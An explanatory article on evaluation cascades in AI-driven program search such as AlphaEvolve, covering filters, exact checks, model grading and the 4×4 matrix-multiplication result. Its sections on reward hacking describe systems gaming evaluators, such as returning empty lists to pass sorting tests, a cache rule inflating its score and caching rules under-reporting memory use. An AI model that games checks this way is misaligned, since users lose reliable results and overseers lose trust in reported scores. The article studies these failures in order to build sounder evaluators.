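# Evaluation cascades that combine cheap filters, exact checks and model feedback

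## What is an evaluation cascade?

An evaluation cascade is a sequence of tests for candidate computer programs or mathematical constructions. A candidate reaches the next test, which usually takes more time or computation, only if it does well enough on the earlier ones. Engineers and mathematicians use cascades when a machine proposes far more candidates than they can test properly. The term became well known in 2025 through AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, in which language models rewrite programs and automatic tests score the results.

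Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, report that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, drew about a million programs from its language model. For many problems of interest, a single evaluation can take minutes, and they typically ran 150 evaluators in parallel to keep up with 15 processes that generated code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of programs, but Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to test each one. At that rate, testing two thousand candidates would take 200,000 compute-hours, or nearly 23 years on one machine. A search that ran the full test on every candidate would run it even on programs that crash in the first second.

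### Where the candidates come from

The candidates come from a loop called evolutionary program search. The user supplies a starting program, which may be trivial, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a numerical score. The loop picks an earlier program as the parent, puts its code into a prompt and asks a language model for an edited version. The evaluator scores the edited program, and the loop stores the program and its score in an archive. The loop then picks the next parent from the archive, usually favoring high scorers. FunSearch puts two earlier programs into each prompt, in ascending order of score, and the model writes the next in the series. FunSearch keeps programs out of its archive if they exceed the time or memory limit or return invalid output.

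A candidate can be a program that produces the object the user wants, rather than the object itself. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. Ordinary local search adds or removes an edge and keeps the change if the graph improves. Program search instead edits a program that either builds a graph directly or searches for a good one for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The search program's score is that of the best graph it finds. Counting a graph's edges takes almost no time, but evaluating a program that searches for 100 seconds takes that long for each candidate.

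In the simplest version of the loop, the parent is always the best program so far. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines the parent as the program x with the highest score S(x) in H_t, the set of all programs evaluated by round t. With N edited versions per round and T rounds, the search evaluates N × T candidates; one of the paper's set-ups used 16 versions and 100 rounds, or 1,600 candidates. This greedy rule can stall at a program that every small edit makes worse, even though a quite different program would do better. Many systems therefore organise the archive to preserve variety.

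An island model splits the archive into several populations that evolve separately, so one early success cannot take over the search. FunSearch periodically clears the worst half of its islands and restarts each from a copy of a top program on a surviving island. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a later open-source system, occasionally migrates programs between islands.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an archive that keeps the best candidate of each kind. The user chooses a few features, such as program length and memory use, and divides each into ranges to form a grid of cells. A new candidate enters the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the candidate outscores the occupant, so a short program can stay in the archive even when longer ones score higher.

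It is unclear how much this machinery helps. Gupta and colleagues started from the greedy rule and added the components of OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, one at a time. They compared 30 such designs on 12 model-problem pairs, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design was significantly better than the greedy rule after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and the complete OpenEvolve-style versions ranked last. The best design simply used a random earlier program as the parent one time in five. The study covered three mathematical problems, with models of at most 120 billion parameters and five runs per design, so the result may not carry over to larger systems. All of these designs depend on S(x). If the evaluator overrates a bad program, the search generates new programs from it and may report it as the winner.

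### Three kinds of test on one small task

Suppose the task is to evolve a routine that sorts any list of whole numbers, quickly, in code that a colleague can read.

A cheap filter could run each new routine on ten fixed lists of at most five numbers, with a time limit of a tenth of a second. This only estimates whether the routine is correct, because ten right answers make correctness more likely but don't prove that the routine will sort an eleventh list. The filter here is a heuristic, but it could also be a trained model, such as a small network trained on the code and test results of earlier routines to predict from a new routine's code whether it will sort correctly.

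An exact check determines whether a candidate has a precisely stated property, with no estimation error. For example, a computer can run a routine on all 19,173,961 lists of up to eight whole numbers from 1 to 8 and compare each output with the right answer. At ten microseconds a list, this takes a little over three minutes. A routine that passes is correct for all of those lists. A machine-checked proof could cover lists of every length, if a person or program can find one. Checking two thousand candidates exhaustively would occupy one processor for more than four days. If a filter first discarded nine in ten, checking the rest would take about eleven hours.

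Neither test measures whether a colleague can read the code. A line count is easy to compute, but a routine written as one unreadable line can score well on it. So the user may have a language model read each surviving routine and grade its simplicity from 0 to 10. This is model feedback, which is any grade, verdict or comment that a language model produces about a candidate.

Model feedback and the trained filter are both learned stages, meaning their verdicts come from a trained model rather than a fixed computation. A learned stage can still be deterministic. For goals that nobody can put into a formula, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends that an expert repeatedly pick the better of two outputs, and that the user then fit a simple statistical model to those choices and score candidates with it. The same candidate will always get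 the same score, which is useful, but the score is still an estimate of the expert's taste from a limited number of choices.

Here is how four invented routines might fare:

| Routine | Ten short lists | All 19,173,961 lists | Simplicity grade | Sorts any list of whole numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insertion sort | passes | passes | 8 | yes |
| Bubble sort that stops after four sweeps | passes | fails | none | no, only lists of up to five numbers |
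| Routine that counts the 1s, 2s and so on up to 8, then writes them out in order | passes | passes | 9 | no, it loses every 9 |
| Fast merge sort that needs half a second to load | exceeds the time limit | never runs | none | yes |

The counting routine does sort all 19 million lists, so passing it was correct. But "exact" describes the property tested, not the goal behind it, and the user stated a property (correct on numbers from 1 to 8) that is narrower than the goal (correct on any whole numbers). This gap can be harder to spot in real cases. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve exploiting verifiers that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version of it. A program can test a function at a thousand points without any error while the function dips below zero between two of them.

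### Gates and added scores

A stage can act on the search as a gate or as an added score. A gate only passes or discards a candidate. An added score contributes to the candidate's total, where a good result on one quality can offset a poor result on another.

Suppose one correct routine has a speed score of 0.90 and a simplicity grade of 4, and another has a speed score of 0.80 and a simplicity grade of 9. If simplicity is a gate that requires a grade of at least 3, both pass and the faster one wins. If the gate requires at least 5, the faster routine is rejected regardless of its speed. If there is no gate and the total score is speed plus 0.03 times the simplicity grade, the routines score 1.02 and 1.07, so the simpler one wins.

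Google Cloud's advice on scoring correctness conflicts. Its guide on optimisation targets recommends keeping correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failing score regardless of its speed. *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead recommends returning the share of tests passed. A program that passes four tests out of five then scores 0.8, and the search can distinguish it from one that is far from correct. A strict gate gives the search no direction while every candidate is still wrong. Partial credit does give it direction, but also admits wrong programs to the archive as possible parents. Choosing weights carefully reduces the conflict. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a game-playing program whose score is the number of matches won plus w times the share of points scored. With w below 1, points break ties but can never outweigh a win.

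One stage can also both filter candidates and contribute to their fitness score. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for rules that decide which parts of a language model's stored record of a long text to delete when memory runs short. Each candidate rule first had to load without a syntax error. In the main run, it was then tested on 2% of a long-text benchmark and, if it scored above a threshold, on 5%. Only rules that passed this larger test entered the archive, with a fitness of 0.25 × S₁ + 0.75 × S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the scores on the smaller and the larger sample. The cascade also includes an exact check on the form of the output. A rule that chooses token by token must return exactly the permitted number of positions, all different and all within the text. The rule's quality remains an estimate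 throughout the search.

### False passes, false rejections and reward hacking

A false pass is a bad candidate that a stage lets through. The bubble sort that stops after four sweeps is a false pass of the cheap filter, since none of the ten lists is long enough to expose it. A false rejection is a good candidate that a stage discards, like the merge sort that loads too slowly. A learned stage, such as a grading model, can make both errors. It may give a high mark to tidy code that hides needless work, or a low mark to a clear routine written in an unusual style.

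"Good" and "bad" here refer to what the user wants, not to the property a stage tests. An exact check, such as the counting routine, can therefore produce a false pass even when it works exactly as designed.

Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. A well-known case involves sorting and predates language models that write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, on a faulty sorting routine. The tests measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the routine return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The exhaustive check described above would have caught this because it compares each output with the full correct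 answer, but a check of order alone would accept the empty list on all 19 million inputs.

Definitions differ on whether reward hacking requires a purpose. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, counts an attempt only when the agent carries out the exploit and its commands show what the exploit was for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, requires only that a system improve the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The wider definition fits evolutionary search better, because GenProg had no purposes in any meaningful sense and a language model that edits code may produce an exploit by mistake. In one of the runs that Poudel and colleagues describe, an edit dropped the few characters of code that trimmed the selection to the right size. The rule then kept the entire record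 and received an artificially high score. The loop cannot distinguish such a score from a legitimate one, so it is likely to select the program as a parent. Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the exact requirement on the output, which now rejects such a rule as invalid before it is scored for quality.

That repair worked because someone could state precisely what the rule had done wrong. This may not be possible for every mistake a filter or a grading model makes, and some of those mistakes remove good candidates before any exact test runs. Anyone who relies on a cascade therefore needs to know which errors from the filters and grading models remain after the exact tests.

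## How does AlphaEvolve score its candidates?

AlphaEvolve's users write the evaluator as a Python function, `evaluate`, which returns a dictionary of numbers, one for each quality they want to measure. By convention, higher numbers are better, so users reverse the sign of any quantity that should be small, such as running time. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the dictionary for an image classifier contains its accuracy, a score based on its prediction error, and the average of the two.

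The scoring function can be very simple, as in the graph problem described earlier, but for a machine-learning problem it may have to train and test a model. When the language model is later prompted to edit a program, the prompt usually includes that program's scores. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising several scores often works better than optimising one, even when the user cares about only one. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different measures differ in structure, and a prompt containing such programs leads to more varied edits.

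### The optional stages

In its simplest form, AlphaEvolve runs `evaluate` in full on every candidate. Section 2.4 of the May 2025 white paper describes optional ways to make evaluation more efficient or more flexible.

AlphaEvolve's cascade first runs each candidate program at small scale to catch faulty ones early. It then uses groups of increasingly difficult test cases, and a candidate reaches each group only if its earlier results are promising enough. The small run should rarely discard anything of value, because a program that crashes on a small input would probably crash on a large one too. Dropping a working program for mediocre results on easy cases is riskier, since some methods have an advantage only on hard ones.

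For model feedback, a separate call to a language model grades a quality of the candidate, such as simplicity. The user can add this grade to the dictionary of scores or use it to reject candidates that grade poorly.

Parallel evaluation shortens the wait for a candidate's result but, unlike a cascade, doesn't reduce the total computation. A test that takes 100 compute-hours would run for more than four days on one machine, and no further edit could build on the result until then. If the work splits into independent pieces, such as runs of a search program from different random starting points, 400 machines can finish it in 15 minutes.

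### What rank means

Novikov and colleagues used the cascade in their best-known experiment, a search for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. They scored each candidate by its rank, which the 2 × 2 case illustrates.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the result C. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write it out as follows:

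- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The entries of C then need only additions and subtractions:

- c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆
- c₁₂ = p₂ + p₁
- c₂₁ = p₆ + p₃
- c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then p₁ = 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 and p₂ = 3 × 8 = 24, so c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂ = 22. The schoolbook method gives the same result, 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22.

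Mathematicians represent the multiplication of two matrices as a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. A method like Strassen's corresponds to a decomposition of that tensor into simple terms, one for each multiplication. The number of terms is the rank of the decomposition, which counts multiplications but not additions. Strassen's method has rank 7, and the schoolbook method has rank 8.

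Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when the entries are matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks. Applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again inside each block takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. When this step is repeated for larger matrices, the total work grows roughly as n^2.807 for n × n matrices. A rank-48 method for the 4 × 4 case lowers the exponent to about 2.7925.

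### Scoring a program that looks for decompositions

The candidates in this experiment are programs that search for decompositions, rather than the decompositions themselves. The starting program was a standard numerical optimiser that filled a decomposition with random numbers, measured how far the result was from the target tensor, and adjusted the numbers step by step to reduce the error.

Novikov and colleagues tested an evolved version of the program on a set of target matrix sizes, running it through the cascade with many random seeds, which give it different starting numbers. They recorded the lowest rank it reached on each target and the share of seeds that reached that rank.

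Suppose three programs each get 20 seeds on the 4 × 4 target. Program A reaches rank 49 on two seeds, program B reaches rank 49 on nine, and program C reaches rank 48 on one. A and B tie on lowest rank, but B is the better starting point for further edits because it reaches that rank on more seeds. Lowest rank alone would give the search little guidance, since ranks are whole numbers and improvements are rare, so most edits would leave the score unchanged. If rank takes priority over the share of seeds, C beats both, although it fails on 19 of its 20 seeds. That priority is sensible here because only one valid decomposition of rank 48 is needed.

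The share is the less reliable of these two measures because it is estimated from a limited number of runs, whereas a correct rank-48 decomposition remains valid however rarely the program produces one. An early stage with few seeds can therefore miss a good program. A program that succeeds on 5% of seeds has about a 60% chance of failing on all of ten seeds, but less than a 1% chance of failing on all of a hundred.

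The decomposition also has to be exact. A numerical optimiser produces entries such as 0.4997, which may give only an approximate decomposition, so the evaluator rounds each entry to the nearest integer or half-integer. Computers can calculate with these numbers without rounding error, which lets the evaluator check whether the terms add up to exactly the right tensor. In the 4 × 4 case, it compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, and the decomposition fails if any of them differ.

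The prompt included a plain-language request for programs that produce nearly whole-number solutions. Over 15 successive edits, the evolved program gained a penalty for entries far from any multiple of one half, with a weight that grows from zero as the optimiser runs. It also gained random noise, a changing limit on large values and several other features.

All of these changes affect either the loss function (the error measure that the program tries to reduce) or other internal settings. AlphaEvolve scores the final decomposition, not the loss, so a bad loss function makes the program search badly but can't raise its score. If the evaluator had rewarded a low loss instead, an edit could have improved the score just by redefining the loss.

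The rounding rule rejects some correct decompositions because they contain fractions other than halves. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives a rank-48 decomposition of the 4 × 4 tensor with entries such as −3/8 and 1/4. As written, it would fail after rounding to halves, although rescaling the factors of each term can remove some of these fractions. Rounding to halves is simpler to implement, but an exact check can allow more numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an open challenge to find a rank-47 decomposition, accepts any complex algebraic numbers, which include all fractions and their roots, but not decimals.

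### The 48-multiplication result since 2025

Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve improved the best known rank for 14 matrix sizes. The result that drew the most attention was a rank-48 decomposition for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. They said AlphaEvolve was the first method to find one, and that nobody had got below rank 49 in the previous 56 years for ordinary number systems such as the fractions, real numbers or complex numbers.

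AlphaEvolve's decomposition is correct, but it is doubtful that it was the first. Epoch AI credits AlphaEvolve with the first one, but Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result in a November 2024 paper on complex-valued solutions found by nonlinear least squares. They also report that Moran, Schwartz and Yuan found that Kaporin's decomposition cannot be rewritten without complex numbers, whereas AlphaEvolve's can.

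The claim also applies only to methods that work on blocks. If a × b always equals b × a, as with ordinary numbers, methods that use fewer multiplications than Strassen's have existed for decades. cp4space (2022), a mathematics blog, cites one by Winograd that uses 48, and MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* cites one from 1970 by Waksman that uses 46 if division by 2 is possible. Matrices do not generally satisfy a × b = b × a, so neither method can replace Strassen's when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote.

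In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted the practical value of the result. He pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For matrices of real numbers, AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications could therefore require anywhere from 50 to 144 real ones, more than Strassen's 49. Dumas and colleagues removed this problem by finding a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's decomposition into one that still has 48 terms but has only fractions as entries.

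Some of Davis's scepticism is still justified. Rank doesn't count additions, and AlphaEvolve's score didn't measure the additions or scalings that an algorithm needs. A direct reading of the fractional version requires 1,216 of these operations besides the 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues reduced the 1,216 to 315, and they still describe removing complex numbers as a first step toward showing that the method is practical.

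In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed 48 as the best known rank over both complex numbers and fractions. Small adjustments to a known decomposition are unlikely to lower it. In *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, Agarwal (2026) proved that getting from one decomposition with fractional entries to any shorter one requires discarding at least 13 of its 48 terms. The proof leaves open whether a rank-47 decomposition exists.

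### How Google checked its engineering results

The white paper also reports four improvements to Google's own computing systems. For these, the final test was usually not a mathematical identity.

| Task | Score during the search | Protection against wrong results | Evidence beyond the search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to data-centre machines | Simulator using past workloads | The program only ranks machines that can already run the job | Recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements across all data centres |
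| Choosing block sizes for a matrix routine used to train Gemini | Running time on Google's TPU chips | Block sizes do not alter the mathematics | Half of the collected input shapes, kept out of the search |
| Simplifying a TPU arithmetic circuit | Chip area and power use | The final proposal had to pass verification | TPU designers confirmed that it was correct |
| Speeding up compiler-generated attention code | Running time | Comparison with the original code on random inputs | Experts confirmed that it was correct for all inputs |

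For scheduling and block sizes, the engineers avoided the correctness problem by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. Even the worst scheduling rule would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. It was still uncertain whether the gains would carry over from the search to real use. The evidence that they did is strongest for scheduling, where measurements after deployment matched the simulator and showed that the new rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The block sizes made the matrix routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

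The attention code comes closest to a cascade with an exact check at the end. Every proposed change was tested on random inputs, which can expose common errors with little compute but may miss one that only a rare input triggers. Experts gave only the final version a much stronger test, confirming that it was correct for every input. The core routine became 32% faster.

The circuit result is weaker evidence of a useful discovery. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, but the software that later turns the design into hardware found the same improvement independently. All four accounts come from Google, and Davis, though impressed by the figures, wrote that the accounts contain too little information to assess in depth.

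### Which parts did the developers test separately?

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. They ran them on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

On matrix multiplication they made five comparisons with the full system:

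- always editing the initial program, so that no evolution took place;
- leaving problem-specific information out of the prompt;
- switching off the part that evolves the prompt's own instructions;
- evolving only the loss function instead of the whole file;
- using one small language model instead of a mix of small and large ones.

The AlphaEvolve paper tests only the first two changes on kissing numbers. Every removal made the results worse. The published curves average three independent runs for each setting.

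None of these experiments removed the cascade or the model feedback, so the white paper contains no measurement of how much either contributes. The results sections mention the cascade only for matrix multiplication and describe no run that used model grades. A fair test of the cascade would compare the best exact ranks found by two versions with the same computing budget, one using the cascade and the other running the full evaluation on every candidate. Testing model feedback on simplicity would also require an independent judgement of which programs are simpler, because the grades can't be used to check themselves.

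Davis raised a related objection in June 2025. He lists the cascade and language-model feedback among AlphaEvolve's many optional settings. The right settings may greatly improve the results, he wrote, but finding them can take an unknown amount of experience and experiment. He argued that nobody could tell how well the system works with its defaults without knowing how much tuning was done for the published results. He asked the developers to publish the human time, the computing time and the number of attempts with different settings, for failures as well as successes.

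In partial defence, the white paper says that its approach to mathematical problems often needs less initial tailoring by experts than traditional methods, and that most of the matrix results, including the 4 × 4 one, began from a simple program. But a simple starting program doesn't rule out a lot of work on the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that best led it to valid solutions. This supports Davis's concern about hidden effort, but the finding is about the work of stating the problem, so it can't show whether the cascade in particular needs much tuning.

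### Google Cloud's three tiers

Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, and its 2026 documentation is more prescriptive than the white paper. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluator into three tiers.

**Validation** tests the program's syntax, compilation and security to check that it is safe and can run. If a candidate fails, the evaluator stops without running the tiers that need more compute and returns a penalty such as −1,000,000,000,000.

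**Verification** runs the program on functional tests and gives partial credit. Even firm requirements can be scored as penalties that shrink as the program gets closer to meeting them.

**Performance evaluation** measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use, once a program has proved correct.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests smaller penalties of −10,000 or −100,000 for failed validation, and adds that AlphaEvolve ignores programs with such scores. A user should still check the penalty against the scale of the real scores. For example, if delivery routes are scored as minus the total distance in kilometres, a working plan of 50,000 kilometres scores −50,000. A crashed program would score higher than that plan with a penalty of −10,000, but lower with a penalty of −100,000.

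Google Cloud's tiers check in turn whether the program runs, whether it is correct and how good it is. In the white paper's cascade, by contrast, each stage can apply the same kind of test to harder cases, and the user can set any standard for "promising enough". The designs are compatible, since a user could put a series of increasingly difficult tests inside the performance tier.

At the end, the evaluator returns one overall score for AlphaEvolve to maximise, the separate scores and penalties behind it, and text about what went wrong. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* also explains that this text goes into later prompts. A specific message about a failed test can therefore help the language model avoid the same bug, while a vague one such as "evaluation failed" is of little use.

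*Evaluator implementation patterns* also includes the instruction "Don't offload score calculation to the LLM; compute it deterministically within your evaluator harness." This appears to contradict the white paper, in which a language model's grade may be one of a program's scores. How serious the contradiction is depends on what "score calculation" means.

The instruction can be read narrowly, as applying only to how the total score is calculated. The evaluator should combine the running time, memory use and penalties with a fixed formula instead of having a language model decide on a total, but one of the numbers in the formula could still be a model's grade. The surrounding text favours this reading. The same list of performance tests allows estimates from random simulations, so Google Cloud does not require every input to be free of chance. Google Cloud also explains the instruction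 by saying that AlphaEvolve tries to increase the total, which is a reason to fix how the total is computed.

On a broad reading, a language model's judgement should not influence the score at all. The white paper's first option, adding grades to the dictionary, would then be bad practice. Its second option, a gate that discards programs, would be somewhat better because it can leave the remaining programs' scores unchanged, but a model's judgement would still affect which programs survive.

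The instruction's wording fits the narrow reading better, but Google Cloud's advice is closer to the broad one. For readable code, a goal very similar to the white paper's example of simplicity, *Context and prompt configuration* recommends computed measures such as the number of independent paths through the code. For goals that depend on taste, the documentation suggests fitting a small statistical model to an expert's choices and scoring with that, as described earlier. Both methods use a fixed computation where the white paper would use a language model.

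The two documents can be reconciled in theory if a language model grades one quality and a fixed formula computes the total. The formula would always give the same total for the same grades, but it would not correct a wrong grade.

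## Which errors of earlier stages can a later exact check correct?

When an earlier stage grades a candidate too highly, a later exact check still discards the candidate if it lacks the property being tested. The check cannot recover a good candidate that an earlier stage discarded, measure any other quality, or undo the influence that a bad candidate has already had on the search.

### What a chain of gates guarantees

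Let f be a quick-to-compute score with threshold t, m a language model's score with threshold s, C an exact check of a property P, and G the user's goal. In the sorting task, f could be the share of ten short lists that a routine sorts correctly, with t = 1, and m could be a grade for simplicity, with s = 5. P is the property of sorting all 19 million lists correctly, and C checks it by testing the routine on every list. G is the full task, including speed and readable code.

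If every stage is a gate, the cascade accepts a candidate x only if x passes all of them. The accepted set A is therefore an intersection:

A = {x : f(x) ≥ t} ∩ {x : m(x) ≥ s} ∩ {x : x has P}

A is the intersection of the sets of candidates that pass each stage, so every accepted candidate has P. Adding the model's gate can shrink A but cannot add a candidate that violates P. A grading model that returned random numbers, or always scored broken code higher, might leave A empty, but it could not make the cascade accept a routine that fails on any of the 19 million lists.

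The strongest case for putting learned stages before an exact check is that the user has to trust only the check, as far as P is concerned. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to spacecraft controllers. A language model or a classical optimiser proposes a controller with a certificate, a mathematical function that may establish a guarantee about the controller's behaviour. The search can return only a candidate whose certificate passes the check.

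Novikov and colleagues make a similar claim for AlphaEvolve. They write that automatic evaluation allows it "to avoid any incorrect suggestions from the base LLM", the language model that proposes the edits. Later in the white paper, they say more cautiously that it lets them "substantially sidestep LLM hallucinations". The first claim is justified for the matrix decompositions, where the evaluator compares every coefficient. It is too strong for the attention code, because a wrong edit could have passed the tests on random inputs and survived until experts examined the final version.

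The guarantee also requires C to be a gate, so that no routine that fails C can outrank one that passes. Suppose a routine gets 1 point for passing C plus 0.2 times its simplicity grade, which runs from 0 to 10. A routine that fails C with a grade of 9 scores 1.8, while one that passes with a grade of 3 scores only 1.6. Any weight below 0.1 prevents this, because even a perfect grade then adds less than the 1 point for passing. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) weights its rewards in the same way to train a language model. A correct answer in the right format gets at least 1.60 points, more than any incorrect answer can get.

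Even an exact check that makes no mistakes cannot recover good candidates that an earlier filter rejected. Suppose a search proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are good, and P coincides with the goal, so C never makes a mistake. The filter passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, so 16 good and 98 bad candidates reach C. If C is an in-loop check, it discards all 98 bad candidates and keeps the 16 good ones. The filter has saved 886 exact checks but lost four good candidates.

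### Good candidates that never reach the check

The exact check, C, cannot correct the filter's four false rejections because it never runs on those candidates. Adding gates before C loses more good candidates, since each one has to pass every gate. If a grading model with the same error rates followed the filter and made errors independent of the filter's, only about 13 of the 20 good candidates would reach C.

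A search can recover from a false rejection if it generates the same candidate again and then accepts it. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses when this works, using a model of a system that generates candidates, verifies them, stores the accepted ones and retrains on them. If the number of valid items is finite, the system eventually finds them all under several conditions. One is that each undiscovered item has at least some fixed minimum chance of acceptance whenever the system generates it.

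Random false rejections can meet this condition. If the filter passes a good candidate 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, it will reject the candidate three times in a row less than 1% of the time. But most cheap filters give the same result every time. The slow-loading merge sort will exceed the time limit however often the search proposes it. Such a filter permanently excludes the four candidates, along with any improvements the search might have built on them.

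The simplest way to reject fewer good candidates is to lower the threshold, but this also lets more bad ones through. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, using 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to mark automatically. With a threshold of 1, a learned score accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a threshold of 7, it accepted 62.4% and 18.1%. They also tested fixed rules that compare an answer with the reference solution. The strictest accepted almost no wrong answers but only 10.1% of the correct ones, so a fixed rule can discard more good candidates than a learned stage.

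Another repair is to use f only to decide which candidates C tests first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) formalizes the relation between the two scores. The verifier alone determines acceptance, and the preliminary score matters only through h(r), the probability that an answer with score r will pass the verifier. A low score then delays a candidate instead of discarding it. However, if the computing budget runs out before every candidate is tested, the ranking in effect filters out the rest.

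The user can also send C a random sample of the rejected candidates to estimate how many good ones the filter discards. This works poorly when good candidates are rare, because finding none in the sample is then only weak evidence that the filter is safe. In the example, four of the 886 rejected candidates are good, and a sample of 100 has only a 38% chance of including any of them.

### Qualities missing from the property

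The example assumed that P and G coincide. If G requires something that P leaves out, a candidate can belong to A without being good, like the counting routine that loses every 9.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to a few numbers or a single verdict, so it can give the same result to candidates that differ in ways the user cares about. Even a formal proof has this limit. Jain and colleagues use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and note that its kernel "cannot check intent", so people still have to review the theorem and the assumptions behind it.

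A learned gate can help by discarding some candidates that have P but miss the goal. By the intersection argument, it cannot admit any that violate P. But if the gate lets through a candidate that has P and misses the goal, C will not catch it.

The lasting fix is to add the missing quality to P, but someone must first notice that it is missing. *VeriEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves agents for tasks such as database work, revises its evaluator when an accepted result exposes a flaw in it. In the experiments, finding those flaws required a separate verifier. The paper also discusses a simpler warning sign, a difference between the accepted results of a weaker and a stronger agent. This difference would have flagged all three wrong results, but also 10 of 18 correct ones.

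If nobody can state the missing quality precisely, the user can limit the claim instead. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Hongmin Li, 2026) argues that a program test or proof checker justifies only the claim that a candidate satisfies the stated constraints, and that a broader scientific claim needs further evidence. Limiting the claim makes the report accurate without changing the candidate. This would have helped with *Vulcan* (2025), where evolved caching rules appeared to improve performance partly because they under-reported their own memory use, which the evaluator did not check.

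### The order among candidates that all pass

C does not distinguish between candidates that pass, so something else has to rank them if the user wants one winner or the search has to favour some parents over others. If a language model's score is used, errors in the score carry over into the ranking. In the four-routine table, insertion sort and the faulty counting routine both pass the exhaustive check, but their simplicity grades are 8 and 9, so ranking by grade puts the faulty routine first.

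*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a training method in which a model judge compares only the answers that passed the verifier and sorts them into tiers. If four answers pass and two tie in the middle, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 before a final adjustment. The judge alone decides the order of the passing answers, but it cannot overturn the verifier's rejection of an answer.

Tao and colleagues use a fixed rule to divide answers into passes and failures, then apply a learned score within each group. They rescale the learned scores to between −α and α for failures and between 1 − β and 1 + β for passes. With α and β both at 0.1, every pass scores at least 0.9 and every failure at most 0.1. But the ranges stay apart only if α + β is less than 1, and the formula allows each to be as large as 1. With both at 0.6, a failure can score 0.6 and outrank a pass that scores 0.4. Tao and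 colleagues report that simply blending the two signals tended to destabilise training. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise found that separating the two signals with a gate worked better than adding the verifier's reward at every step.

Keeping the groups apart stops the model from overruling C, but it doesn't correct mistakes in how the model ranks the candidates that pass. Jain and colleagues give evidence of how much ranking can matter, although neither of their rankings came from a language model. In one task, a controller had to dock a spacecraft under a speed limit, and the certificate guaranteed docking within a certain number of time steps. Two versions of the search kept certified designs but ranked them differently. Ranking by simulated performance led to a median guarantee of 344 steps, while ranking by the guarantee itself led to 152.

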